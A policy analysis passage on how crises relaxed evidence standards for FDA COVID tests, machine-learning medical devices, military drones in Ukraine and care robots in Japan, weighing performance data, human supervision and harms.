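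Antibody tests check the blood for the immune response to a past infection. They can't reliably show whether someone is infected now, and before 2020 doctors made little use of them in outbreaks. The FDA assigned its reviewers to diagnostic tests instead, and on 16 March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests without authorization. A company had to validate its own test, notify the FDA and state in its reports that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the results could not diagnose an infection. Only laboratories certified for complex testing were supposed to use the tests. The FDA chose this policy because, as Shah and Shuren explained in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, early access would help researchers learn how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies brought immunity.

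MD+DI (2021) reported that 37 antibody tests were on the market at the end of March and about 164 a month later. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) found that some sellers had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder", and that one falsely announced that it had an EUA. The FDA's website listed companies that had notified the agency, and buyers mistook the list for a sign of approval. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly believed would diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, but the real figure was close to 20%.

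On 31 March, 113 members of Congress also urged the government to deploy antibody tests quickly so that people could prove their immunity and go back to work. The Trump administration promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and made insurers cover them at no cost to patients, according to Oakes (2021), in *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*. The public was using the tests as proof of immunity, although the FDA had relaxed its rules for them as a research tool.

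For that purpose, even a decent test does badly when few people have had the disease. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 have been infected, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would correctly identify 45 of the 50 but also give a positive result to about 48 of the 950 who were never infected. More than half of the people with a positive result would have no antibodies. At Laredo's 20% specificity, there would be 760 false positives. Someone who wrongly believes they are immune may stop taking precautions and end up worse off than if they had not been tested, whereas a passenger whom the ferry's defibrillator fails to shock is no worse off than if there had been no defibrillator.

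The FDA reversed the policy on 4 May. It gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to apply for an EUA, though they could keep selling while they waited. The agency also set minimum performance requirements for the first time, at 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity overall, on at least 30 positive and 75 negative samples. Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute had begun running companies' tests on its own panel of 30 positive and 80 negative frozen samples. By early 2021, two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute had evaluated turned out to lack adequate performance data. That share may not hold for the whole market, because some of the tests it evaluated were ones the FDA already wanted to know more about.

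By 1 February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert. CLP reported that the FDA delisted some tests because the company had never applied for an EUA or had itself withdrawn the product, so not all 225 were bad tests. Delisting also did not remove the kits that laboratories already had. The tests that passed review look much better. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* gives estimated specificities of about 95% to 100% for the 61 distinct tests that had an EUA in November 2020.

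In February 2021, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy was flawed. They said that, in hindsight, they would not have let antibody tests onto the market without review, even with the original limits. They acknowledged that other factors may have driven the flood of tests, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". They also wanted the government to be able to evaluate tests itself before the next outbreak starts. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints long passages of their article.

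The FDA had waived the requirement for an emergency use authorization (EUA) for these tests, so emergency authorization is not to blame for these problems. The EUA was already a relaxed standard.

The inspector general found similar problems with diagnostic tests, which qualified laboratories could use from 29 February while they prepared an application. Of the first seven laboratories to do so, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. When the FDA later analyzed 125 applications for laboratory-developed diagnostic tests, it found such problems in 82. The inspectors could not say how much these problems harmed public health. There is a better case for the diagnostic policy than for the antibody policy, because the alternative in early March was hardly any diagnostic testing, while treatment for Covid-19 did not depend on antibody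 results. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had joined the diagnostic program.

### Where weaker evidence paid off

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine is the clearest success. The FDA had told vaccine makers that it wanted at least 50% efficacy and a median of two months' follow-up, a much shorter follow-up than it would want for full approval. In a trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December 2020 and approved it on 23 August 2021, when longer follow-up put efficacy at 91%. In those eight months, Americans received about 200 million doses, and more than 300,000 Americans died of Covid-19. If the FDA had waited for full approval, Americans would have gone without this vaccine through the worst winter of the epidemic.

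The short follow-up missed a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, which monitoring revealed in spring 2021. The FDA added a warning that June. The agency had given up months of observation, but it still had a large randomized trial, and its own staff reviewed the data before anyone outside a trial got a dose.

The FDA also temporarily accepted weaker evidence for COVID-19 diagnostic tests. In February 2020 most developers couldn't get samples from infected patients, so the FDA accepted contrived samples, which laboratories make by adding inactivated virus to ordinary human specimens and which are less reliable than patient samples. It authorized 59 tests on this basis and sent developers standard reference material so that users could compare the tests' performance. In May, when patient samples had become easier to get, the FDA began recommending them again. Of the 237 developers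 who answered the inspector general's survey, 65% had found it at least somewhat challenging to adapt to changing requirements, and some had to repeat their experiments.

### Two machine-learning devices

A few of the authorized products were closer to autonomous systems. On 26 May 2020, the FDA authorized CLEWICU, software from the Israeli company CLEW Medical. It reads data from intensive-care patients' records and monitors, and warns staff up to eight hours ahead of respiratory failure (the patient will need a breathing tube) or hemodynamic instability (the patient will need drugs to support the circulation).

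The evidence was retrospective. CLEW built its models on data from 2006 to 2017 from two hospitals in Massachusetts and tested them on data from two others, collected between December 2019 and March 2020. According to the FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* (2020), neither set included a single Covid-19 patient. The performance figures were low:

| Prediction | Crises it caught | Alerts that were right |
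|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 53.7% | 4.7% |
| Hemodynamic instability | 56.9% | 18.5% |

The software missed nearly half of the respiratory failures and gave about 20 false alerts for each correct one. When the FDA authorized the software, MedTech Dive reported a slightly higher share of correct alerts, 5.5%. CLEW asked to correct the tables a week later, and the FDA (2020) agreed.

Software with figures like these may still be useful to an overstretched ward, provided a false alert requires only a glance at the patient. The limits in the FDA's (2020) authorization letter suit that use. Trained staff had to treat each alert as one piece of information among several, the software could not replace normal monitoring, and CLEW could not advertise it as safe or effective. But the FDA waived its quality-system rules for manufacturing. It also let hospitals use CLEWICU on intensive-care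 patients without Covid-19, because it thought separating the two groups would not be feasible. That September, the FDA (2020) authorized a rival product, COViage, only for adults with confirmed Covid-19.

CLEWICU later met an ordinary standard for at least one of its two predictions. In February 2021 the FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route to predict hemodynamic instability, the better of the two (Brusco, 2021).

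The second device, the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, is an armband that shines light into the upper arm and reads the pulse for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model checks the readings for signs of conditions such as abnormal clotting, which is common in Covid-19. The armband then shows a red, green or blue light, with blue meaning the result is inconclusive. The FDA's authorization letter (2021) describes two studies of people without symptoms. In a hospital, the armband correctly classified 98.6% of 69 infected people and 94.5% of 398 uninfected ones. In a school, it correctly classified all 7 infected people and all 412 uninfected ones.

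The hospital and school results are hard to reconcile. At the hospital's rate of false red lights, the armband should have given about 23 in the school, but it gave none. Perhaps hospital patients have more of the other conditions that turn the light red, such as sepsis and cancer. It matters which rate applies elsewhere. If 1% of the visitors to a stadium are infected, then at the hospital rate about 54 of every 1,000 visitors would get a false red light and 10 would get a correct one. The school study also included only seven infected people, so an armband that caught two-thirds of infections would have had about a 6% chance of catching all seven.

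In response, the FDA allowed only trained staff to use the device, and only as a second check on people over five who had no symptoms and a normal temperature. They could not use it to diagnose Covid-19. Tiger Tech also had to compare 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green ones with same-day laboratory tests, and submit the full results within a year of starting distribution. This resembles Koopman and Wagner's proposal to require less proof before driverless cars launch and more afterwards.

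Both authorizations show how much the "no alternative" criterion depends on how officials describe the need. The fact sheet for CLEWICU mentions early warning scores, which hospitals already used to spot deteriorating patients, but does not count them as an alternative because they do not predict those two specific events. Almost any new product has no alternative if the description of the need includes how the product works, as it did for the armband. The FDA found no approved device that prevents the spread of Covid-19 "by identifying certain biomarkers" in people without symptoms.

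### Which parts of the standard moved

Emergency authorization relaxed the evidence requirement most, as Congress had intended. A separate law relaxed liability, including for approved products. The authorizations for CLEWICU and the armband still required human supervision. Supervision was also required for antibody tests, but it was not ensured in practice because nobody checked in advance who was buying them. It is harder to judge whether performance standards fell, since the FDA often had no fixed minimum to lower. The antibody thresholds of May 2020 were new, and CLEWICU's figures suggest that a product that performs poorly can be authorized when officials see no approved alternative.

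Some of these safeguards carry over to autonomous systems, such as having an outsider examine the data before launch, even briefly, and making the permission expire. The EU's AI Act has a time-limited emergency exemption. But vaccines and test kits don't choose and carry out actions, and CLEWICU only advises. A nurse who gets 20 false alerts can ignore the next one, but software that adjusted the drugs by itself would have acted on all of them. The armband comes closest to making a decision, because its instructions include a decision tree for admitting people or turning them away, and a guard who follows the tree adds little judgment.

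Antibody tests were also unusually easy to check. With 110 frozen samples, the National Cancer Institute could identify a bad test in an afternoon. No comparable panel exists for driverless cars, and showing that one is safe takes many millions of miles of driving. A regulator that allowed one on the road because it "may be effective" would depend far more on the company's later reports.

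## Drones in war: accepting more failures and less testing

In 2001 the Pentagon's testing office concluded that the Predator, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, was "not operationally effective or suitable". That autumn, after the September 11 attacks, Predator teams were among the first troops the United States sent to Central Asia, and some of the aircraft fired missiles over Afghanistan. Unlike the antibody tests of 2020, which companies sold before any regulator had examined them, the Predator had been tested, and its commanders knew what was wrong with it.

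The aircraft was only partly autonomous. A pilot in a ground station flew the take-off and landing by remote control, and people decided when to fire. On the way to its operating area, the aircraft could follow a programmed path while the pilot left the seat.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) lists the defects that testers found in the Predator. It located targets inaccurately, and its communications were ineffective. Crews could not launch it in any visible moisture, including fog. When it flew from a base 400 miles away, as the Pentagon required, it could not stay over its target area long enough. Its pictures were too poor at the required range of 30,000 feet, so it had to fly lower, where air defences could reach it. The testers also judged it unreliable and too hard to maintain. The magazine gives no percentage for mission reliability, but the losses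 give some idea of it. The Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators since the programme began, most of them over enemy territory. By then, the Air Force had received ten systems of four aircraft each.

At least three more or less predictable crashes followed in the Afghan campaign. Two happened because ice formed on the wings when the aircraft flew through cloud. A de-icing system existed, but its weight would have meant fewer sensors or shorter flights. The satellite link also dropped out at times and was very hard to restore, which may have contributed to the losses.

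Commanders wanted the Predator anyway because it could circle for up to 24 hours and send live video, while satellites and U-2 spy planes often delivered pictures that were days old. In Afghanistan, the crews of AC-130 gunships watched that video on their way to a target, so they no longer had to make a pass or two to get their bearings. One Air Force general who had read the test report found it interesting "because [the Predator is] working well with us".

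The general and the testers could both be right, because the testers compared the aircraft with the Pentagon's written requirements and the general compared it with an old photograph. A crash also cost $2.5 million but killed no crew, and the Air Force was already buying seven or eight spare aircraft a year to replace losses.

The testing office itself was moving towards the general's kind of comparison. DOT&E's director, Thomas Christie, wrote in its *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) that his staff were looking for systems they could test faster, including ones already known to increase American capability as they stood. He also wanted testers to tell commanders what a system could do so far, not only whether it had passed at the end. But he asked for faster testing without waivers, and warned that there may be no time to fix a weapon once soldiers have it.

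There was less evidence for the armed version. About a year before the magazine's article, the Air Force fired 16 Hellfire missiles from Predators at old tank hulks. Twelve were direct hits, three landed just behind the tank, and one missed by miles, which an official blamed on the missile. With only 16 shots, the true hit rate could be from about 48% to 93%. Firing at empty tanks on a test range also couldn't measure how often a crew would choose the wrong target. The Central Intelligence Agency ran the armed flights in Afghanistan and disclosed little about them, so the magazine cautioned that claims of success might be overstated.

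### How jamming cuts the link

Most of the drones in Ukraine are far cheaper than a Predator. The typical attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries an explosive charge. Its pilot steers by watching video from its camera. The drone depends on two radio signals, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. Jamming works best near the target, where the defenders put their jammers and the pilot's signal is weakest. A drone that dives low may also lose contact behind a hill or a building. If it loses its link and has no guidance of its own, it usually crashes.

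Onboard guidance takes over for this last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, finds it on the video and locks onto it. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own* likens this to a camera's autofocus. Once locked on, the drone doesn't need the radio, so jamming no longer stops it.

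The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, traces this technique to Russia's Lancet drones in the second half of 2023 and describes Ukraine's version as a response to Russian jamming. In June 2025 it noted that such drones still relied on people to tell targets apart. The software has since begun to help find targets. In October 2026, a soldier quoted in Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»* said that AI can spot a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot may not see it at all.

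### Hit rates, and who measured them

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate at 10–20% for piloted drones and 70–80% for those with AI guidance, so that a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives 30–50% for piloted drones and about 80% for guided ones. These are analysts' figures for a battlefield, where drones are not randomly assigned to targets. Units may save guided drones for the targets they suit best, which would make guidance look more effective than it is. The two sources roughly agree on guided drones but differ widely on piloted ones, perhaps because a pilot's success depends so much on skill and on how heavily the enemy is jamming.

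The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* gives the rules of a test the ministry ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) dates the test to September. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed with two hits in three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

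With only three attempts, a drone that hits half the time would pass this test half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would fail about one time in five. Six of the seven drones passed, so the group as a whole probably hits more often than it misses, but a buyer can't tell from the test which of the six is best.

A more serious gap is that the ministry's description doesn't mention anything the drones were supposed to avoid, such as a civilian van or a Ukrainian vehicle. The FDA's minimum requirements for antibody tests covered negative samples as well as positive ones, but the drone test measures sensitivity and not specificity.

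Unusually, units were using automatic guidance in combat before the ministry held its first large test under a single scenario. The ministry said successful strikes with AI guidance had already risen tenfold since the start of the year, but gave no absolute number. Its forces use more than 70 systems that rely on AI and computer vision. The standard of evidence had therefore been very low, but it was rising by September.

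### Why a drone that often misses can be worth buying

The average cost of a hit is the price of a drone divided by its hit rate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a piloted drone costs $500 and a guided one $700. Using the middle of each range:

| Hit rates from | Piloted: drones and cost per hit | Guided: drones and cost per hit | Guidance pays if a guided drone costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
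| CSIS (15% and 75%) | 6.7 drones, $3,330 | 1.3 drones, $930 | $2,500 |
| Kirichenko (40% and 80%) | 2.5 drones, $1,250 | 1.25 drones, $880 | $1,000 |

Even the worst figure in the table is a small fraction of the price of an armoured vehicle. If the vehicle is worth $1 million, an army whose drones miss 99 times in 100 would still spend only $50,000 to destroy it. Predators cost too much for their buyers to accept that failure rate.

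The table also shows that a guided drone costing more than $1,000 is a poor buy on price alone for a unit whose pilots already hit 40% of the time. It may still be worth having because trained pilots are scarcer than drones, and a pilot who needs one flight instead of three can attack more targets in a day.

The calculation, however, counts each miss only as a lost drone. That is reasonable over an empty field, where a miss leaves the army about as well off as it would have been without the drone, but wrong wherever a stray drone can hit someone.

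### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that soldiers mostly steer remotely. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, attributes the growth to Russian FPV drones, which have made it nearly impossible to drive ordinary vehicles near the front. The vast majority of missions are supply runs. Others evacuate the wounded, lay or clear mines, or attack. According to AP, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has described a successful assault in which no human soldiers took part.

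Here the baseline, delivery by truck, has clearly become worse. When a truck could reach a trench in ten minutes, no brigade would have wanted a slow robot that might get stuck. Now the truck would probably not arrive, and the driver might die. A brigade can follow the same rule as before, sending whatever is most likely to get the supplies through without killing anyone, and now choose the robot.

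But the mission count doesn't measure how reliable the robots are. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission and earn points that they can spend on equipment. This gives them a reason to report as many successes as they can, and the total leaves out failed missions. The harm from a failure also depends on the load. A breakdown that would waste the robot and a crate of water on a supply run leaves a wounded soldier lying in the open during an evacuation.

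### Does a person have to approve each strike?

Ukraine has accepted weak evidence and frequent misses, but officially it still keeps human supervision. The ministry said of the September test that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Sources disagree about how binding this is.

Sources disagree about Ukraine's rules on autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from a Ukrainian government platform, reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. The same article later reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that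 Ukraine prohibits any use of AI during the final stage. That can't be literally true, because a few weeks later the ministry tested AI guidance for that stage in order to buy it. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that she knew of no legislation, regulation or formal strategy, only a white paper with no legal force, which stated that the government did not aim to limit military AI.

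The ministry's wording fits Bondar's account best. The ministry calls the human decision one of its "ethical principles" and cites no law or order. Soldiers seem mostly to have followed this principle in autumn 2026, since those interviewed in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) said in October that the decision to attack stays with people. Human verification is therefore most likely the ministry's own working rule and not required by statute, so the ministry could presumably drop it without a vote in parliament.

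According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was already testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. Cyber Daily's *Ukrainian official advocates for artificial intelligence, autonomous drones for battlefield deployment* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, called in April for drones that can identify targets on their own. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Zelenskyy warned in October that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year.

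Even when soldiers keep to the rule, guidance can commit them to an attack that they might want to call off seconds later. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on from 500 metres away takes about 18 seconds to arrive, and a civilian car can pull up next to the target in that time. If the enemy is jamming the link, the pilot can't call the drone off. A pilot couldn't call off an unguided drone either, but it would probably crash before reaching the target.

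Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that "human in the loop" is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. His criticism seems too sweeping for a pilot who finds a tank on the video and selects it, but it applies much better to a tired pilot who confirms a box around something he hasn't identified himself.

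### The "Terminator mode" test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian team had let drones attack without a human decision in a 2024 trial near Bakhmut. The team sent ten quadcopters towards the front line in what he called "Terminator mode", with no video feed or any other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew ordinary drones over the area and found, he said, that the quadcopters had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

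Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this, and he sells drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he says his company has not repeated it, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) also calls it a one-off. That doesn't rule out similar trials by other companies.

If this happened as he described, safety depended entirely on the choice of area. The drones were not assigned to tell soldiers from medics or villagers, so the team had to be certain that only enemy troops were there. The team also had no good way to find out if it was wrong. A later flight over the area can show what the drones hit, but not what they mistook it for. The case for deploying an unproven system early assumes that someone will notice its failures and can withdraw it, and neither is true of drones that nobody can watch or recall.

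### Failures that kill the wrong people

The best-documented case so far is a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then select its final target itself, using software trained to recognise propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, without reaching the tanks.

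There is fairly strong evidence that no person was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which had an antenna for an operator or sent any radio signal. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Ukraine's word alone, which matters because each side in a war has reasons to accuse the other. Reporters photographed small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of two similar drones, though not in the one that killed the three people, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Ukrainian experts also said they had read the unencrypted memory of the fatal drone's computer and found terrain images and code listing the kinds of object it should attack.

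Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. There are earlier reports of harm. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) mentions attacks by another model, the V2U, on groups of people, including at markets, but it is an AI-generated summary and much weaker evidence than wreckage. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine has changed* confirms that the V2U selects its own targets and that Ukrainian forces intercepted one in October 2025.

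The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia malfunctioned, but its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city, so the deaths were not simply the result of a software error. If everything had worked, the drone would have blown up propane tanks where people buy fuel. The case also shows that it is hard to predict the harm a failure will do from its type alone, since the same fault, clipping an obstacle, would only have wasted a drone over a field.

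There is less evidence about friendly troops. Bondar told GZERO Media that human control in Ukraine is "more like a safety measure" than an ethical principle, because object recognition and classification have gone wrong in some cases. Neither army publishes a rate for such errors, and a low number of known cases would be weak evidence of safety. Autonomy is useful when jamming cuts a drone's data link, but as Mako points out, a drone without that link may leave no operator logs or video.

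The same gap weakens liability. Commanders remain legally responsible for the weapons they use, but Mako asks who would answer for a wrong strike in practice: the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state. Ukraine hasn't relaxed the law on this point, but proving what happened has become harder.

### The Red Cross's objections and Ukraine's replies

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged states since 2021 to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on those whose effects users can't adequately predict and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and on the time, area and scale of use, for instance allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off. The ICRC argues that the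 law requires a person to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, and that nobody can judge this without knowing what the weapon will strike, when and where. States have negotiated for years without agreeing on binding rules. The word "autonomous" also remains ambiguous, and ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds told UNITED24 Media that clarity is clearly needed.

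Danylo Tsvok, who runs the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, argues from necessity. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому, як досягти 100% автономності* (2026), he calls AI Ukraine's asymmetric answer to an enemy with greater numbers. He also accepts part of the ICRC's case, telling AP that the goal is battlefield efficiency and is "not about reaching 100% autonomy". Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, thinks that any country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has.

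The necessity argument is strong on urgency and lack of alternatives, since Ukraine can't quickly find more soldiers or stop Russia from jamming. The same argument is not very credible from Russia, which started the war that created its need. Even for Ukraine, the argument doesn't address harm to bystanders who gain nothing from the strike, which is the ICRC's main concern.

In practice the two positions conflict less than the debate suggests, and mainly over drones that search an area and attack the people they find, as the quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account did. A pilot who selects an armoured vehicle and lets the drone steer the last 500 metres is still choosing the target. Robots that carry ammunition to a trench are hardly a concern. The interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian drones are mostly not a concern either, because there are few civilians in the air to hit by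 mistake. UNITED24 Media credits interceptors with nearly 30% of aerial kills and, with AI assistance, success rates of up to 95%.

An army could quickly switch to drones that select their own targets. A drone that follows the vehicle its pilot selected already has the camera, computer and explosive it would need to select and attack one by itself. Mako notes that military institutions write rules for a piece of hardware and then keep the hardware for years, although a software update can greatly expand what it does within a week. He also expects other armies to feel compelled to follow once one army makes such attacks routine, including those that would rather keep a person in charge.

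## Care robots in ageing societies: accepting fewer staff

Japan had about 2.12 million care workers in October 2024. It will need about 2.72 million by fiscal 2040, according to prefectural estimates totalled by the health ministry (2026). The workforce needed to grow by 63,000 people a year from 2022 to keep up with demand. Instead it shrank in 2023, for the first time, and barely changed in 2024, according to the Cabinet Office (2026). In November 2025 there were 4.12 vacancies for every person looking for care work.

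Japanese governments have responded partly by subsidising machines. Since 2024 they have also let some care homes that use the machines employ fewer people. In the four-part standard, this lowered the requirement for human supervision but hardly changed the performance required of the machines.

### What counts as a care robot

Japan's industry ministry defines a robot as a machine that senses information, decides what to do and acts physically. Most of the care robots that nursing homes buy do less than this. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examined a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, of which 26% had at least one robot.

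| Kind | What it does | What it decides by itself | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensor | Detects that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help | When to alert staff | 14.9% |
| Lifting aid | Helps a worker move someone, for example from bed to wheelchair | Almost nothing | 7.7% |
| Mobility robot | Helps a resident walk, bathe or use the toilet | Small adjustments, such as braking on a slope | 5.3% |
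| Communication robot | Talks to residents or keeps them company | How to respond, usually from a limited repertoire | 2.8% |

Only the communication robots regularly act autonomously, and they do the least care work. A lifting aid is more like a power tool. Humanoids that could do a carer's physical work are still prototypes. In 2025, researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo demonstrated AIREC, a 150-kilogram robot that can roll a person onto their side, but they did not expect care homes to have such a machine before about 2030.

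Machines that touch frail people have their own safety standard, ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014. It covers robots that carry people, robots that assist their movements and mobile servant robots, but not medical devices. The manufacturer lists the ways its robot could hurt someone, such as tipping over or crushing a hand, and estimates each risk. The manufacturer must then change the design to remove the danger where possible, add protection such as an emergency stop or a limit on force, and warn users about any remaining risk.

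There is no sign that the shortage has weakened this standard. If anything, Japan's hopes for care robots helped create it, because manufacturers had no agreed way to show that their machines were safe. But the standard has little bearing on staffing. It does not cover bed sensors with no moving parts, and a certificate can show that a lifting aid is unlikely to injure anyone, but not that 18 workers with lifting aids can do the work of 20.

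### From twenty workers to eighteen

Japanese care homes must employ at least one full-time-equivalent nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. A home with 60 residents who need care must therefore have at least 20 full-time workers. Each works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so with 20 workers, an average of fewer than five are on duty at any time, with about 13 residents each.

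In 2024 the health ministry began to allow 0.9 workers per three residents in "specified facilities", which are mostly private homes with care. A home with 60 residents could now employ as few as 18 people. The idea came from SOMPO Care, which operates such homes and proposed it to a government working group in December 2021, according to a background paper for the Regulatory Reform Council (2023). The conditions for using the lower ratio are important because the company stood to save on wages.

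According to the health ministry's summary of the 2024 changes, a home must put a sensor in every room (though residents can ask staff to turn theirs off), give every care worker a headset and keep its records digitally. It must divide up the work, for example by giving cleaning and meal preparation to assistants. It also needs emergency staff who live nearby, regular equipment checks and individual visits to residents who need them.

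The home then tries the new arrangement for at least three months with ordinary staffing, and has to show that:

- care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care;
- total working hours and overtime have fallen;
- residents' wellbeing and workers' stress have not got worse.

A care facility can reduce staffing only to the level it achieved in the trial, and it must report every year. The FDA asked much less of antibody test sellers in March 2020. On paper, the ministry has kept its standard for care and lowered only the number of staff needed to meet it.

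However, the home does not have to show that it tried to hire anyone. The exception has no equivalent of the FDA's "no alternative" criterion, so a home with plenty of applicants can cut its staff on the same terms as one with none. The ministry made the rule because of the shortage, but homes can also use the machines in place of staff they could have hired.

The required figures also leave out falls, injuries, hospital admissions and deaths. Homes measure residents' condition with a wellbeing questionnaire and a test of cognitive function. They may exclude a resident whose scores dropped for reasons unrelated to the new arrangement.

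The night rules go further. Geriatric health facilities, which provide rehabilitation, normally need at least two people on duty at night, or one if they have no more than 40 residents and a way to call for help. Since 2024, the two-person minimum has dropped to 1.6, with at least one person always present, if every resident has a sensor and every night worker has a headset. The ministry made a similar change in 2021 for special nursing homes, which provide long-term care. If 1.6 is an average over the night, one person can be alone with more than 40 residents for 40% of it. That person depends on the sensors to know whom to visit first, and a network fault could stop all their alerts at once.

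### What the trials tested

The ministry based the 0.9 figure on trials in 17 homes in 2022 and 2023, 12 of which belonged to SOMPO Care. The ministry's report on the trials (2023) shows that the number of residents per worker rose from 2.49 to 2.88 in the SOMPO Care homes and from 2.73 to 2.86 in the other five. Only six of the 17 homes ended above the ordinary limit of 3, and the highest reached 3.3. The rule allows 3.33 residents per worker (three per 0.9 workers), slightly more than any home reached in the trials.

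In the 2022 trial, the homes kept enough staff in the building to meet the ordinary rule and had some of them stand by without working. This was a sensible way to protect residents, but it meant the trial could show only how the work goes on a normal day, not what happens when two residents fall at the same time and nobody is on standby.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from machines. In the 2022 trial, daytime hours worked by regular care staff fell from 98% to 76% of the original total. But a separate group of workers assigned to chores such as cleaning and setting out meals accounted for another 17%, so total daytime hours fell by only about 6%. At night there was no such group, and hours fell by 13%, which the ministry attributes to sensors and to moving some tasks to the day shift. Across the trials, the ministry found no significant correlation between a home's technology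 and its staffing, although 17 homes are too few to rule one out.

More trials followed in fiscal 2024. The health ministry's slides of December 2025 cover nine private homes, of which four ended with more than three residents per worker and none with more than 3.14. In the three homes that had started a year earlier, direct care rose from 209 to 232 minutes per eight-hour shift. But the time workers had free for unexpected events, which a home needs in an emergency, fell from 37 to 23 minutes. Ratings of residents' facial expressions improved a lot, but the staff gave those ratings themselves. The slides include no count of falls or other accidents.

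By the end of November 2025, only nine homes, run by three companies, were using the exception, so few residents have been exposed to any risk it carries. Uptake is probably low mainly because most homes need well over the legal minimum number of staff to cover their shifts. Private homes with care averaged 2.6 residents per worker in 2023 and special nursing homes 2.0, so most could have cut staff without the exception.

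That may change, because the ministry's targets include a 33.2% change in staffing ratios between 2023 and 2040. If this means that each worker would care for a third more residents, the average private home would have about 3.5 residents per worker, which is above even the relaxed limit.

The government also wants to make the exception easier to get. A Cabinet Office presentation from February 2026 proposes simplifying the paperwork, which currently requires workers to log their activities in ten-minute blocks. It also proposes reviewing the requirement that direct care take up a larger share of working time. The objection to that requirement is reasonable, because a mattress that turns residents automatically prevents bedsores and reduces direct care time, so a home that buys one may not meet it. But the requirement is also the best safeguard on the list against a home using machines to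 leave people alone for longer, and the government has not said what would replace it.

### Robots that came with more staff

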